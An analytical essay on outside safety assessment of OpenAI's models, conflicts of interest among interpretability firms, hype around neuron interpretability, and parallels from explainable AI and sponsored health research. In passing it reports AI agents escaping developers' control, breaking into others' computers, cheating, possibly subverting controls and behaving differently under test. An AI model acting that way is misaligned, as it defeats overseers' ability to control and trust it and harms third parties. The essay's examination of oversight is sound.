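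This is a strong argument for doing the work, but it doesn't make the work an independent check. If Goodfire helped OpenAI train a model not to cheat and later reported on whether the model still cheated, Goodfire would be judging its own work, possibly with a detector that the training had weakened. For much the same reason, financial auditors face restrictions on auditing accounts they helped prepare. OpenAI could avoid this problem by asking a different organisation, with different tools, to examine any model that Goodfire has helped fix.

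Goodfire's commitment to publish is also less specific than Apollo's. Goodfire will release findings as the collaboration progresses, whereas Apollo has promised two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. Readers will notice if Apollo leaves out one of its four claims, but it would be much harder for them to tell if Goodfire left out a feature it had found.

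### The dispute over access

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI hasn't delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In Apollo's assessment, employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can still approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantial conversation.

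These restrictions matter because staff can tell an examiner where to look, and an examiner who isn't told will probably test something else. An examiner can calculate a probe's error rate from labelled examples without reading anybody's messages, but an employee might know that the probe stopped working during one training run, or that a team ignored its warnings.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, though perhaps not what it showed.

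Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, said auditors need the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI had since fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. All three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves. The firings could easily make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, though they don't by themselves prove that OpenAI was punishing anyone for their views on auditing.

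OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this area at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Security is also a legitimate reason for a company to limit access to its internal systems, especially when its own agents have recently broken into other people's computers.

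Security is a good reason to make assessors work on site using OpenAI's equipment, but a weaker reason to control which employees they can interview there. Transluce accepted the terms but says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The dispute has continued since the work began. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If the account is accurate, Apollo could have particular trouble determining whether models have subverted controls during internal use, because evidence from part of one training run can't answer that question.

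### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

Besides the assessment, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The talks also covered a possible partnership but did not lead to an acquisition. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about independence, or at least about work they couldn't do inside OpenAI. They could also have expected a better offer later. Even after a refusal, the possibility of a sale gives Goodfire a reason to keep OpenAI's leaders happy.

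The prospect of a sale could influence Goodfire more than an ordinary fee would. A developer might pay a few million dollars for an assessment, while the reported price exceeds Goodfire's February valuation by at least $3.75 billion. Someone who owned 1% of the company would gain about $37.5 million from a sale at that price, before any dilution from new shares. Even without falsifying any findings, researchers could spend more time on problems OpenAI wants solved and less on looking for faults it would prefer not to know about.

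A customer has similar but weaker influence, because it can decline to renew a contract. As an investor in Goodfire and a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models. OpenAI might also hesitate to show its most valuable methods to a company partly owned by a rival. These interests and the hope of a sale push in different directions, but they don't cancel out. A reader can't tell from a harsh or mild finding which interest, if any, affected it.

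The talks also suggest that basic research can attract money, not just work on control. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who does basic research on neurons at Goodfire. The possibility of an acquisition therefore gives Goodfire a commercial reason to keep doing some basic research, although it favours work that impresses the likely buyer. Careful checks of somebody else's explanation are less likely to impress one.

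### What protects an examiner

Transluce has the clearest financial separation from OpenAI. It is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could profit from a sale, and neither it nor its staff are taking payment for the assessment. OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Transluce has published an independence policy and will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

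Assessors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security risks. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce hopes to place evaluators inside other AI developers, so it needs companies to keep inviting it. An assessor that publishes an embarrassing report could wait longer for its next invitation, even if it has never accepted money from a developer.

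Being open about the terms gives Transluce some protection. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can contact the committee directly if that process fails. These rights make obstruction more embarrassing for OpenAI, but they don't let Transluce force OpenAI to hand over a model's activations.

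OpenAI's published protocols for all four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually stop people from moving directly between an assessor and the company it assesses. They are useful in a field this small, where an assessor's staff may hope to work at OpenAI and OpenAI researchers may leave for an assessor. But a rule about individuals does little when the company might buy the whole assessor. For Goodfire, a promise not to discuss a sale until some time after an assessment would address the conflict more directly.

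The principles in OpenAI's September announcement also require assessors to give the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly do the same, since describing a weakness too early could help attackers. In the earlier calculation, a delay also reduces L, the cost of a bad finding, which makes a public check easier for a company to accept. However, the public learns of the fault later. A short, fixed delay seems reasonable, but one that the developer could keep extending would amount to a veto on publication.

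In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes giving six METR staff employee-like access and compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR says this raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build its own successors. The report also led to calls for new regulation, which a company would not expect from a publicist it had hired. Still, comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its independence, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't tell its regulator to leave.

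### Whether the law creates a buyer

The OpenAI agreements show that voluntary demand for verification can be fragile, because a company that decides how much outside checking to buy can also decide to buy less. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that they fall short of Altman's separate promise in September.

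Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will need an auditor every year, whether or not they expect a good result. They will no longer have the option of going without one, which the calculation at the start of this section showed to be attractive.

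A law can require an independent audit without requiring the auditor to examine a model's internals. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own safety procedures by reading documents, interviewing staff and inspecting test records, without recording any activations. Unless audits are required to cover internals, the law will create much more demand for compliance expertise than for knowledge of neural networks.

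Interpretability could still enter audits through developers' own claims. If a company says its probes would catch a model planning to deceive it, an auditor who takes the claim seriously has to test the probes, including on cases outside their training data. If the company relies only on behavioural tests, the auditor may have no reason to look inside the model. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave interpretability out of their formal safety claims, because each added claim is another that an auditor could find false.

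Who appoints the auditor will matter too. In financial auditing, companies normally pay their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. If AI developers can choose their auditors, the cheapest audit that satisfies the law will have an advantage, which discourages examining a model's internals because that is expensive. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or collecting the fees itself. It could also require developers to give auditors access to activations when a safety claim depends on them. This requirement would create paid verification work without making every auditor use interpretability before the methods are ready.

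## How interpretability claims grow, and what that does to research

Lawmakers deciding whether audits should cover a model's internals need to know how well interpretability works, and most will learn this from companies and the press rather than technical papers. In October 2026 they could have read that AI was no longer a black box. That news came from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata arguing that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed.

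Goodfire published the essay first, news sites were covering it by mid-October, and the technical paper came out on 10 November. People usually imagine a claim growing in a different order, from a technical result to a company post, then to press coverage and investors.

### What Cammarata argued

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous example, in an early image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron, in any combination that doesn't cause interference. If that is right, researchers can learn almost nothing about how the network works from which concepts share a neuron, and they have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to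 separate the concepts.

Cammarata now thinks researchers, including himself, misread the evidence. He says the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. He also withdraws a second well-known example, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later use, but he now says no later neuron reads that combination.

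He then retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable in the original, but he found 99–100% of those in the improved version easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were broader, such as one for many kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

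There is some evidence against reading InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs applied to its early layers revealed curve detectors that nobody had noticed in individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. Cammarata's 99–100% figure is for the last layer of a modified network, so both results could be right.

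For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and he attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He explains many apparently unrelated jobs as offshoots of an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

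Cammarata calls the whole essay "a working hypothesis". He warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but when he took the score out, early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

Other researchers had already noticed weaknesses in the case for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. *Computation in superposition* takes the view that networks store knowledge in superposition, but says there are few concrete examples of networks computing that way. So there was a good scientific reason to look at neurons again, whatever Goodfire stood to gain.

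### What the follow-up measured

In the November paper, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of those groups.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They then traced which other neurons each neuron worked with, to find out how many roles it had. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although one neuron for Colorado also had a rare role involving tornadoes.

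AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether these descriptions could predict the neuron's behaviour. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject, so even a vague description would often be enough. Passages on closely related subjects would make a harder test.

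The team also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. The result is good, but the test is less demanding than Leo Gao's standard, which requires a model to work as well as before when predictions replace the real activations. Most convincingly, the descriptions helped to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which wrong descriptions would be unlikely to do.

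Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the one in the earlier essay's title. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

### What a 2.9% rise in loss means

The 2.9% result shows that the model's predictions depend mainly on the small share of activations that are strongest at any one time, so a researcher tracing a prediction can ignore most of the weak ones. It doesn't show that 92% of the neurons are unnecessary, since different neurons fire strongly on different tokens. It also doesn't show that the strong activations mean anything to a person, because a network could depend on a few strong neurons that nobody could describe.

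The 2.9% rise in loss may also understate the effect on the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, explains that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Part of any model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, so the avoidable part grows from 0.3 to 0.358, or by about 19%. Qwen's real figures will differ, but avoidable loss always rises by a larger percentage than total loss.

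An average can also hide serious damage to rare behaviour. In an extreme case, the whole rise of 0.058 could come from one token in a hundred. The loss on each of those tokens would then rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely (e^5.8 ≈ 330). There is no sign that this happened, but an auditor looking for a rare harmful behaviour would need to measure the loss on that behaviour separately.

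An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this part of the study on more models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group points out that the 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, a set of neurons that is active for every token and that Goodfire did not touch. With those neurons included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The original finding therefore holds in a somewhat weaker form.

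The group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more than the share for explaining a prediction, because even if all 286,000 neurons had clear descriptions, a researcher would still have to work out how they combined.

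The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which documents it used, and suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. A description based on ordinary text may stop working when a model does something unexpected, which is when safety researchers most need explanations.

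### From hypothesis to headline

On 16 October the Chinese technology site Leiphone published a headline that translates roughly as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons clearly visible". But 99% was Cammarata's lower figure for a single layer of a modified image classifier. His estimate for a language model was about 90%, and he had called it preliminary.

Four days later, International Business Times UK reported in its article on Cammarata that Neel Nanda "disputes it, splitting the field". Nanda reportedly thought the work was interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. That is a disagreement about the work's importance, which is much milder than a split in the field. Some coverage was more careful. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that South African experts considered the findings unverified.

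Journalists were responsible for only some of the exaggeration. Cammarata stated flatly in his title that neural networks are "already clean", and wrote in his summary that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Readers could easily conclude that people understand most of what the models do. He has since acknowledged that some people took his claims too far. He says the work isn't a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

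Investment firms had been making similar claims about Goodfire for some time. Contrary Research described the company as decoding a model's neurons to understand its "internal thoughts", while Goodfire was selling access to SAE features. Sequoia Capital introduced its podcast with Eric Ho by saying his team had "successfully disentangled" superposition. Cammarata has since argued that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation.

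Both accounts are good news for Goodfire, which sells ways to look inside models. It therefore has a commercial reason to be optimistic about interpretability, but less reason to prefer one theory of it. Cammarata's essay also cast doubt on his own best-known research and on the need for SAEs, which Goodfire had built a product around, so publicity was probably not the company's only motive.

The Information reports that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. Some of those talks took place in the summer, before the essay attracted much attention, so its publicity can't explain why they began. Altman may have been interested in the research itself, or in hiring a researcher who had once worked at OpenAI.

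### How other researchers responded

One researcher who supported the essay called it a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. MIT Technology Review linked the excitement to incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, leaving the industry wanting better oversight.

Christopher Potts thought the essay offered little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and complained that the essay gave the public a misleading impression of the field.

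Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they refer to different things. Cammarata estimated the share of neurons that have one main job, while Hilton was describing how much people understand of how a model works overall, including how its neurons interact. Researchers could know what every neuron does and still be unable to explain the model's behavior. There is no agreed way to measure overall understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement that nearly all of the work remains.

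Potts and Hilton responded in October, before Goodfire published its measurements. The November paper makes "hunch" a less fair description. But it does little to address the complaint that understanding single neurons leaves the hardest problems unsolved, and inneratom-ai's counts support that complaint.

Further support came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom did the work in its fellowship programme. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

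In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons were useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results justify more research on neurons, but they are far from a major moment in scientific history. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so Anthropic's researchers aren't entirely disinterested. But Anthropic also made SAEs famous, and might have preferred a result that favoured them.

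### Sparse autoencoders as a wave of attention

It is too early to know whether the essay's publicity will redirect much research. SAEs are a better test because they have been through a full cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment.

Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for clearer features. University groups quickly followed with their own SAE studies. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, Google DeepMind gave away a large collection of SAEs, and Goodfire launched a product based on them. As late as July 2025, Goodfire listed SAEs first when describing current interpretability methods.

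By then the method was already losing support. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had found in tests that simple probes often worked better, and Google DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority. In March 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath explained why Goodfire was moving from SAEs towards studying the geometry of activations. Cammarata's essay followed seven months later.

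Scientific enthusiasm seems to have come before commercial interest. The first university papers appeared before Goodfire existed, and enthusiasm began to decline with research results while Goodfire was still selling SAE features. If sales had been driving the research, researchers would probably have lost interest after customers did.

Anthropic's fame probably helped SAEs spread, since similar earlier work in natural language processing had not spread in the same way. But interest in language models had also grown a great deal by 2023.

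Attention may also have made it easier to overlook the method's problems. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise how much an SAE's errors harmed a model's predictions, perhaps partly because papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. Leo Gao agreed, and added that researchers often compared SAEs with deleting the activations, which does so much harm that an SAE looks good by comparison. Both practices were common in research papers, and most of the people who followed them had no SAE product to sell.

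University researchers later pointed out a more basic problem, which is that SAEs, probes and other methods can all produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. The results on random networks give researchers a scientific reason to be wary of SAEs and to demand similar checks for neurons.

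The decline is partial. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs among the methods behind most interpretability tools. The dates above show when a few leading groups changed direction. A yearly count of papers would better measure what everyone else was doing.

The new interest in neurons also began before the publicity. According to inneratom-ai, Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons could be small and still reflect what a model was doing. Shone and Dunlap published less than six weeks after the first news stories about Cammarata's essay. They could have done the work in that time, but they may well have started earlier, and they give scientific reasons for returning to neurons.

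### Exaggeration outside companies

People with no interpretability product to sell also exaggerate. Christian, in *This Advanced Neural Network Can Explain Its Thought Process (Finally)*, covered a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could show the steps it took to solve a problem. That is useful, but it is far less than explaining a thought process.

Some academics exaggerate in the opposite direction. *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*, a researcher's article in The Conversation, argues that people are likely to understand AI's decisions less and less over time. The claim is too confident, since researchers have much better tools for examining models than they did a few years ago. The writer also had something to sell, since the article mentions their new book on the subject.

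Safety advocates have reasons to emphasise how little anyone knows. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a university talk on existential risk by the physicist Barak Shoshany, who wrote on a slide that "AIs are black boxes" and that no one fully understands them. Henry accepts that nobody fully understands these models, but objects that Shoshany conflates this with being unable to look inside them, which anyone who has a model's weights can do. Henry also agrees with Shoshany's sound warning that a model may behave differently during tests.

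*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes a similar claim by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This is hard to defend as history, because people brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast existed. Amodei runs a company that does interpretability research and also worries about catastrophic risk, and either or both could give him a reason to make the problem sound as large as possible. Optimistic claims help attract customers, and pessimistic ones help persuade donors and governments that the research is urgent.

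### What the attention paid for

The attention that helped make SAEs popular also helped expose their weaknesses. Because so many people were working on SAEs, researchers had free ones to test, benchmarks to test them on, and colleagues who wanted to know the results. If the method had stayed as obscure as its predecessors, its flaws might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Cammarata's essay has had some of the same benefits. It prompted an outside group to test 23 models within about six weeks, although such checks are usually hard to fund. The group now plans to test his 90% estimate by labelling neurons itself. The group can do this work because Goodfire studied open-weight models and published a specific number that others could try to reproduce.

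The check has had far less publicity than the claim. News sites on several continents covered the essay, while inneratom-ai's post on LessWrong at first got no comments.

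## Earlier research agendas that commercial demand redirected

Companies were paying for explanations of AI models years before Goodfire existed. In the late 2010s, lenders, insurers and software vendors took up explainable AI, a field that develops methods for explaining why a model made a particular decision. Researchers have since tested these methods and studied who used them. Medicine and genetics have an even longer commercial history. Some rule changes in those fields affected only some researchers, which makes the influence of money easier to measure.

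### What lenders could use

A bank that uses a model to help make lending decisions has to justify the model to its auditors, to regulators and sometimes to rejected applicants. Scores that show how much each input, such as income or debt, contributed to a decision suit all three audiences. The best-known methods for producing these scores are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula serve as the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint project among the people who worked on it. If v(S) is the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set S, and there are n inputs, the score for input i is

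φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change that i makes to the prediction, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of repayment with no information, 70% given only the applicant's income, 45% given only their debt, and 55% given both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 15. Debt subtracts 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its score is −10. The scores add up to 5, the difference between 55% and 50%.

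LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a vendor could sell the same product to banks with very different models. An exact Shapley calculation for 60 inputs would involve more than 10¹⁸ subsets of those inputs, but software can approximate it quickly.

### Who used the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who had no explanation tools yet. The others described what their organisations had tried. By far the most common type of explanation was a set of scores for how much each input mattered, usually Shapley values.

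One organisation explained credit models for financial institutions. Before a model went live, risk analysts used its Shapley values to check that it relied on the same factors a person would. Customer-support staff could use the values to tell applicants what had counted in a decision, but applicants did not see the values themselves.

Engineers were the main users, and they wanted explanations for debugging. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues describe in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none directly served the people affected by the decisions. The organisations had some good reasons for this. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some could reveal private training data.

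An engineer wants to know why a model makes mistakes, while a rejected applicant wants to know what would change the decision, so they need different research. Counterfactual explanations answer the applicant's question, for example "the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Organisations were interested in these explanations, but the methods could suggest changes that nobody could make. One organisation developed a single score for how explainable a model was, after learning that its clients wanted one. The score helps clients compare models, but it doesn't explain anything to an applicant.

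The sample probably overstates how much companies cared about explanations. Most of the organisations that had experience with explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Fiddler Labs led the interviews with the 20 data scientists and asked whether explainability would help with their problems. Interviewees are likely to say yes to a company that sells explanation software, as Fiddler does.

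### The randomisation test

By then, researchers at Google had shown that some popular explanation methods revealed very little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's answer. A model's weights store what it has learned, so if a method produces nearly the same picture after the weights are replaced with random numbers, the picture can't be explaining what the model learned.

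The team took a trained image classifier and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage, they compared each method's new picture with its original. The pictures from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

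The integrated gradients method gave a more confusing result. People could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost immediately. The method roughly multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to that pixel, so the image stays visible in the scores whatever the model's weights are. For example, a black pixel with a value of zero always scores zero.

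In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained models until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These models could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the model's answer. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the explanations.

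Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so their result is not direct evidence about the lenders' tools. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 follow-up, found that a version of SHAP for neural networks responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the test depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails the test on one task may therefore be informative on another.

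Researchers kept using the test because it was easy to run. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the method it introduced. The more recent finding that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of random networks relies on the same idea. Google paid for the 2018 test even though its own researchers had developed integrated gradients, so a company can fund tests that reflect badly on its own work. Adebayo now leads Guide Labs.

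### Demand or convenience

Many organisations wanted explanations because of commercial demand. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and at times it became a formality. A company that needs explainability only as a formality has little reason to pay for a better method.

Convenience better explains which methods the organisations chose. Over half favoured influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, though only one, an insurer, deployed them. The insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same few unusual drivers. Shapley values, by contrast, were easy to approximate and add to an existing system.

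Organisations also had poor ways of recognising bad explanations. In three of the eight uses, they judged explanations by completeness, which requires the scores to account for the whole prediction. In the loan example, scores of 15 and −10 pass because they add up to 5, but scores of 100 and −95 would pass too. Shapley values meet this standard by design, so meeting it doesn't show that they describe the model well.

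The organisation that explained credit models preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. LIME does have a weakness, since its explanations can change with the randomly altered copies of the input it generates. But a model that relies on something strange ought to have a strange explanation, so a customer who rewards intuitive explanations makes faulty models harder to detect.

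Convenience therefore seems to have decided which methods survived, and undemanding customers gave vendors little reason to improve them. Adebayo and colleagues say that visual appeal often guided the development of image explanations. This affected researchers with nothing to sell too, since attractive pictures are as useful in a conference paper as in a sales pitch.

Interpretability companies face the same kind of customer demand, but it is less of a problem for detectors, because customers can count their mistakes. Explanations are harder to check. Nobody has a known correct answer for why a model judged that a blood sample came from someone with Alzheimer's, just as nobody had one for why a model rejected a loan.

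### Sponsorship in health research

Medicine has the most evidence on whether sponsors change the questions that researchers ask. A review of 36 studies by Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney found that corporate funding steers research towards what benefits industry (reported in Lyons, 2018). Nineteen of the studies compared the topics of industry-sponsored research with those of other research, seven analysed companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews. Companies tended to fund research on things they could sell, which in medicine meant drugs and devices.

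Food companies have a similar preference. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of the projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise and only 10% were about highly processed food. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who worked on the review, adds that these companies also favour studies of single nutrients over studies of whole diets. Companies can add a nutrient to a product they sell, which they can't do with a whole diet.

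Bero also describes research that distracts people from a product's harms. Five tobacco companies funded studies through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects examined whether carpet fumes were harmful and whether office plants improved the air, but none focused on secondhand smoke.

Sponsors also influence what a product is compared with. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a perfectly run trial of this kind would not show whether a competitor's drug worked better. Bero reports that company-sponsored drug trials produced favourable results more often than others, although their methods were no worse on standard measures of bias. The choice of question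 and the decision to publish are therefore more likely explanations than careless work.

Much of this evidence shows only that sponsored and unsponsored researchers study different things. A drinks company that wants research on exercise can sponsor scientists who already study it, without persuading anyone to change topics. The internal documents are stronger evidence because they record what companies were trying to achieve, but only seven of the 36 studies used them.

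Sponsorship and weak baselines work in much the same way in interpretability. A vendor that compares steering only with an unmodified model, and not with prompting, has run the equivalent of a placebo trial. There is no good evidence that AI developers fund interpretability to distract people from harm, as tobacco companies did with their research on indoor air. Anthropic even used interpretability to show that one of its models internally represented its own actions as breaking the rules. But the tobacco industry's plans became public only when lawsuits forced companies to release their documents, so the lack of evidence against AI developers is only mildly reassuring.

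### Scientists who patent

Researchers disagree about whether commercial ties change what university scientists study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out that scientists surveyed on this subject may not notice what influences them. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, avoided this problem by examining what scientists published before and after they applied for a patent.

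Azoulay and colleagues followed 3,862 academic life scientists from 1968 to 1999, of whom 473 patented something. Scientists who patent also tend to publish more, so a simple comparison of those who patented with those who didn't would be misleading. The researchers estimated each scientist's chance of patenting in a given year from their earlier record, and gave more weight to people whose choice was hard to predict. This made the two groups more alike.

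One study measured changes in scientists' research topics by scoring the words in their papers' titles. A word scored highly if scientists with patents used it more than others did. After a first patent, a scientist's score rose by 8.8%, and their papers appeared in journals with 4.2% more authors from companies.

The share of papers with an industry co-author changed the most, rising by 29.4%. Because the average share was only about 7.5%, that is roughly two more such papers in every hundred. The scientists also published between 21% and 27% more after patenting, and the quality of their papers did not fall.

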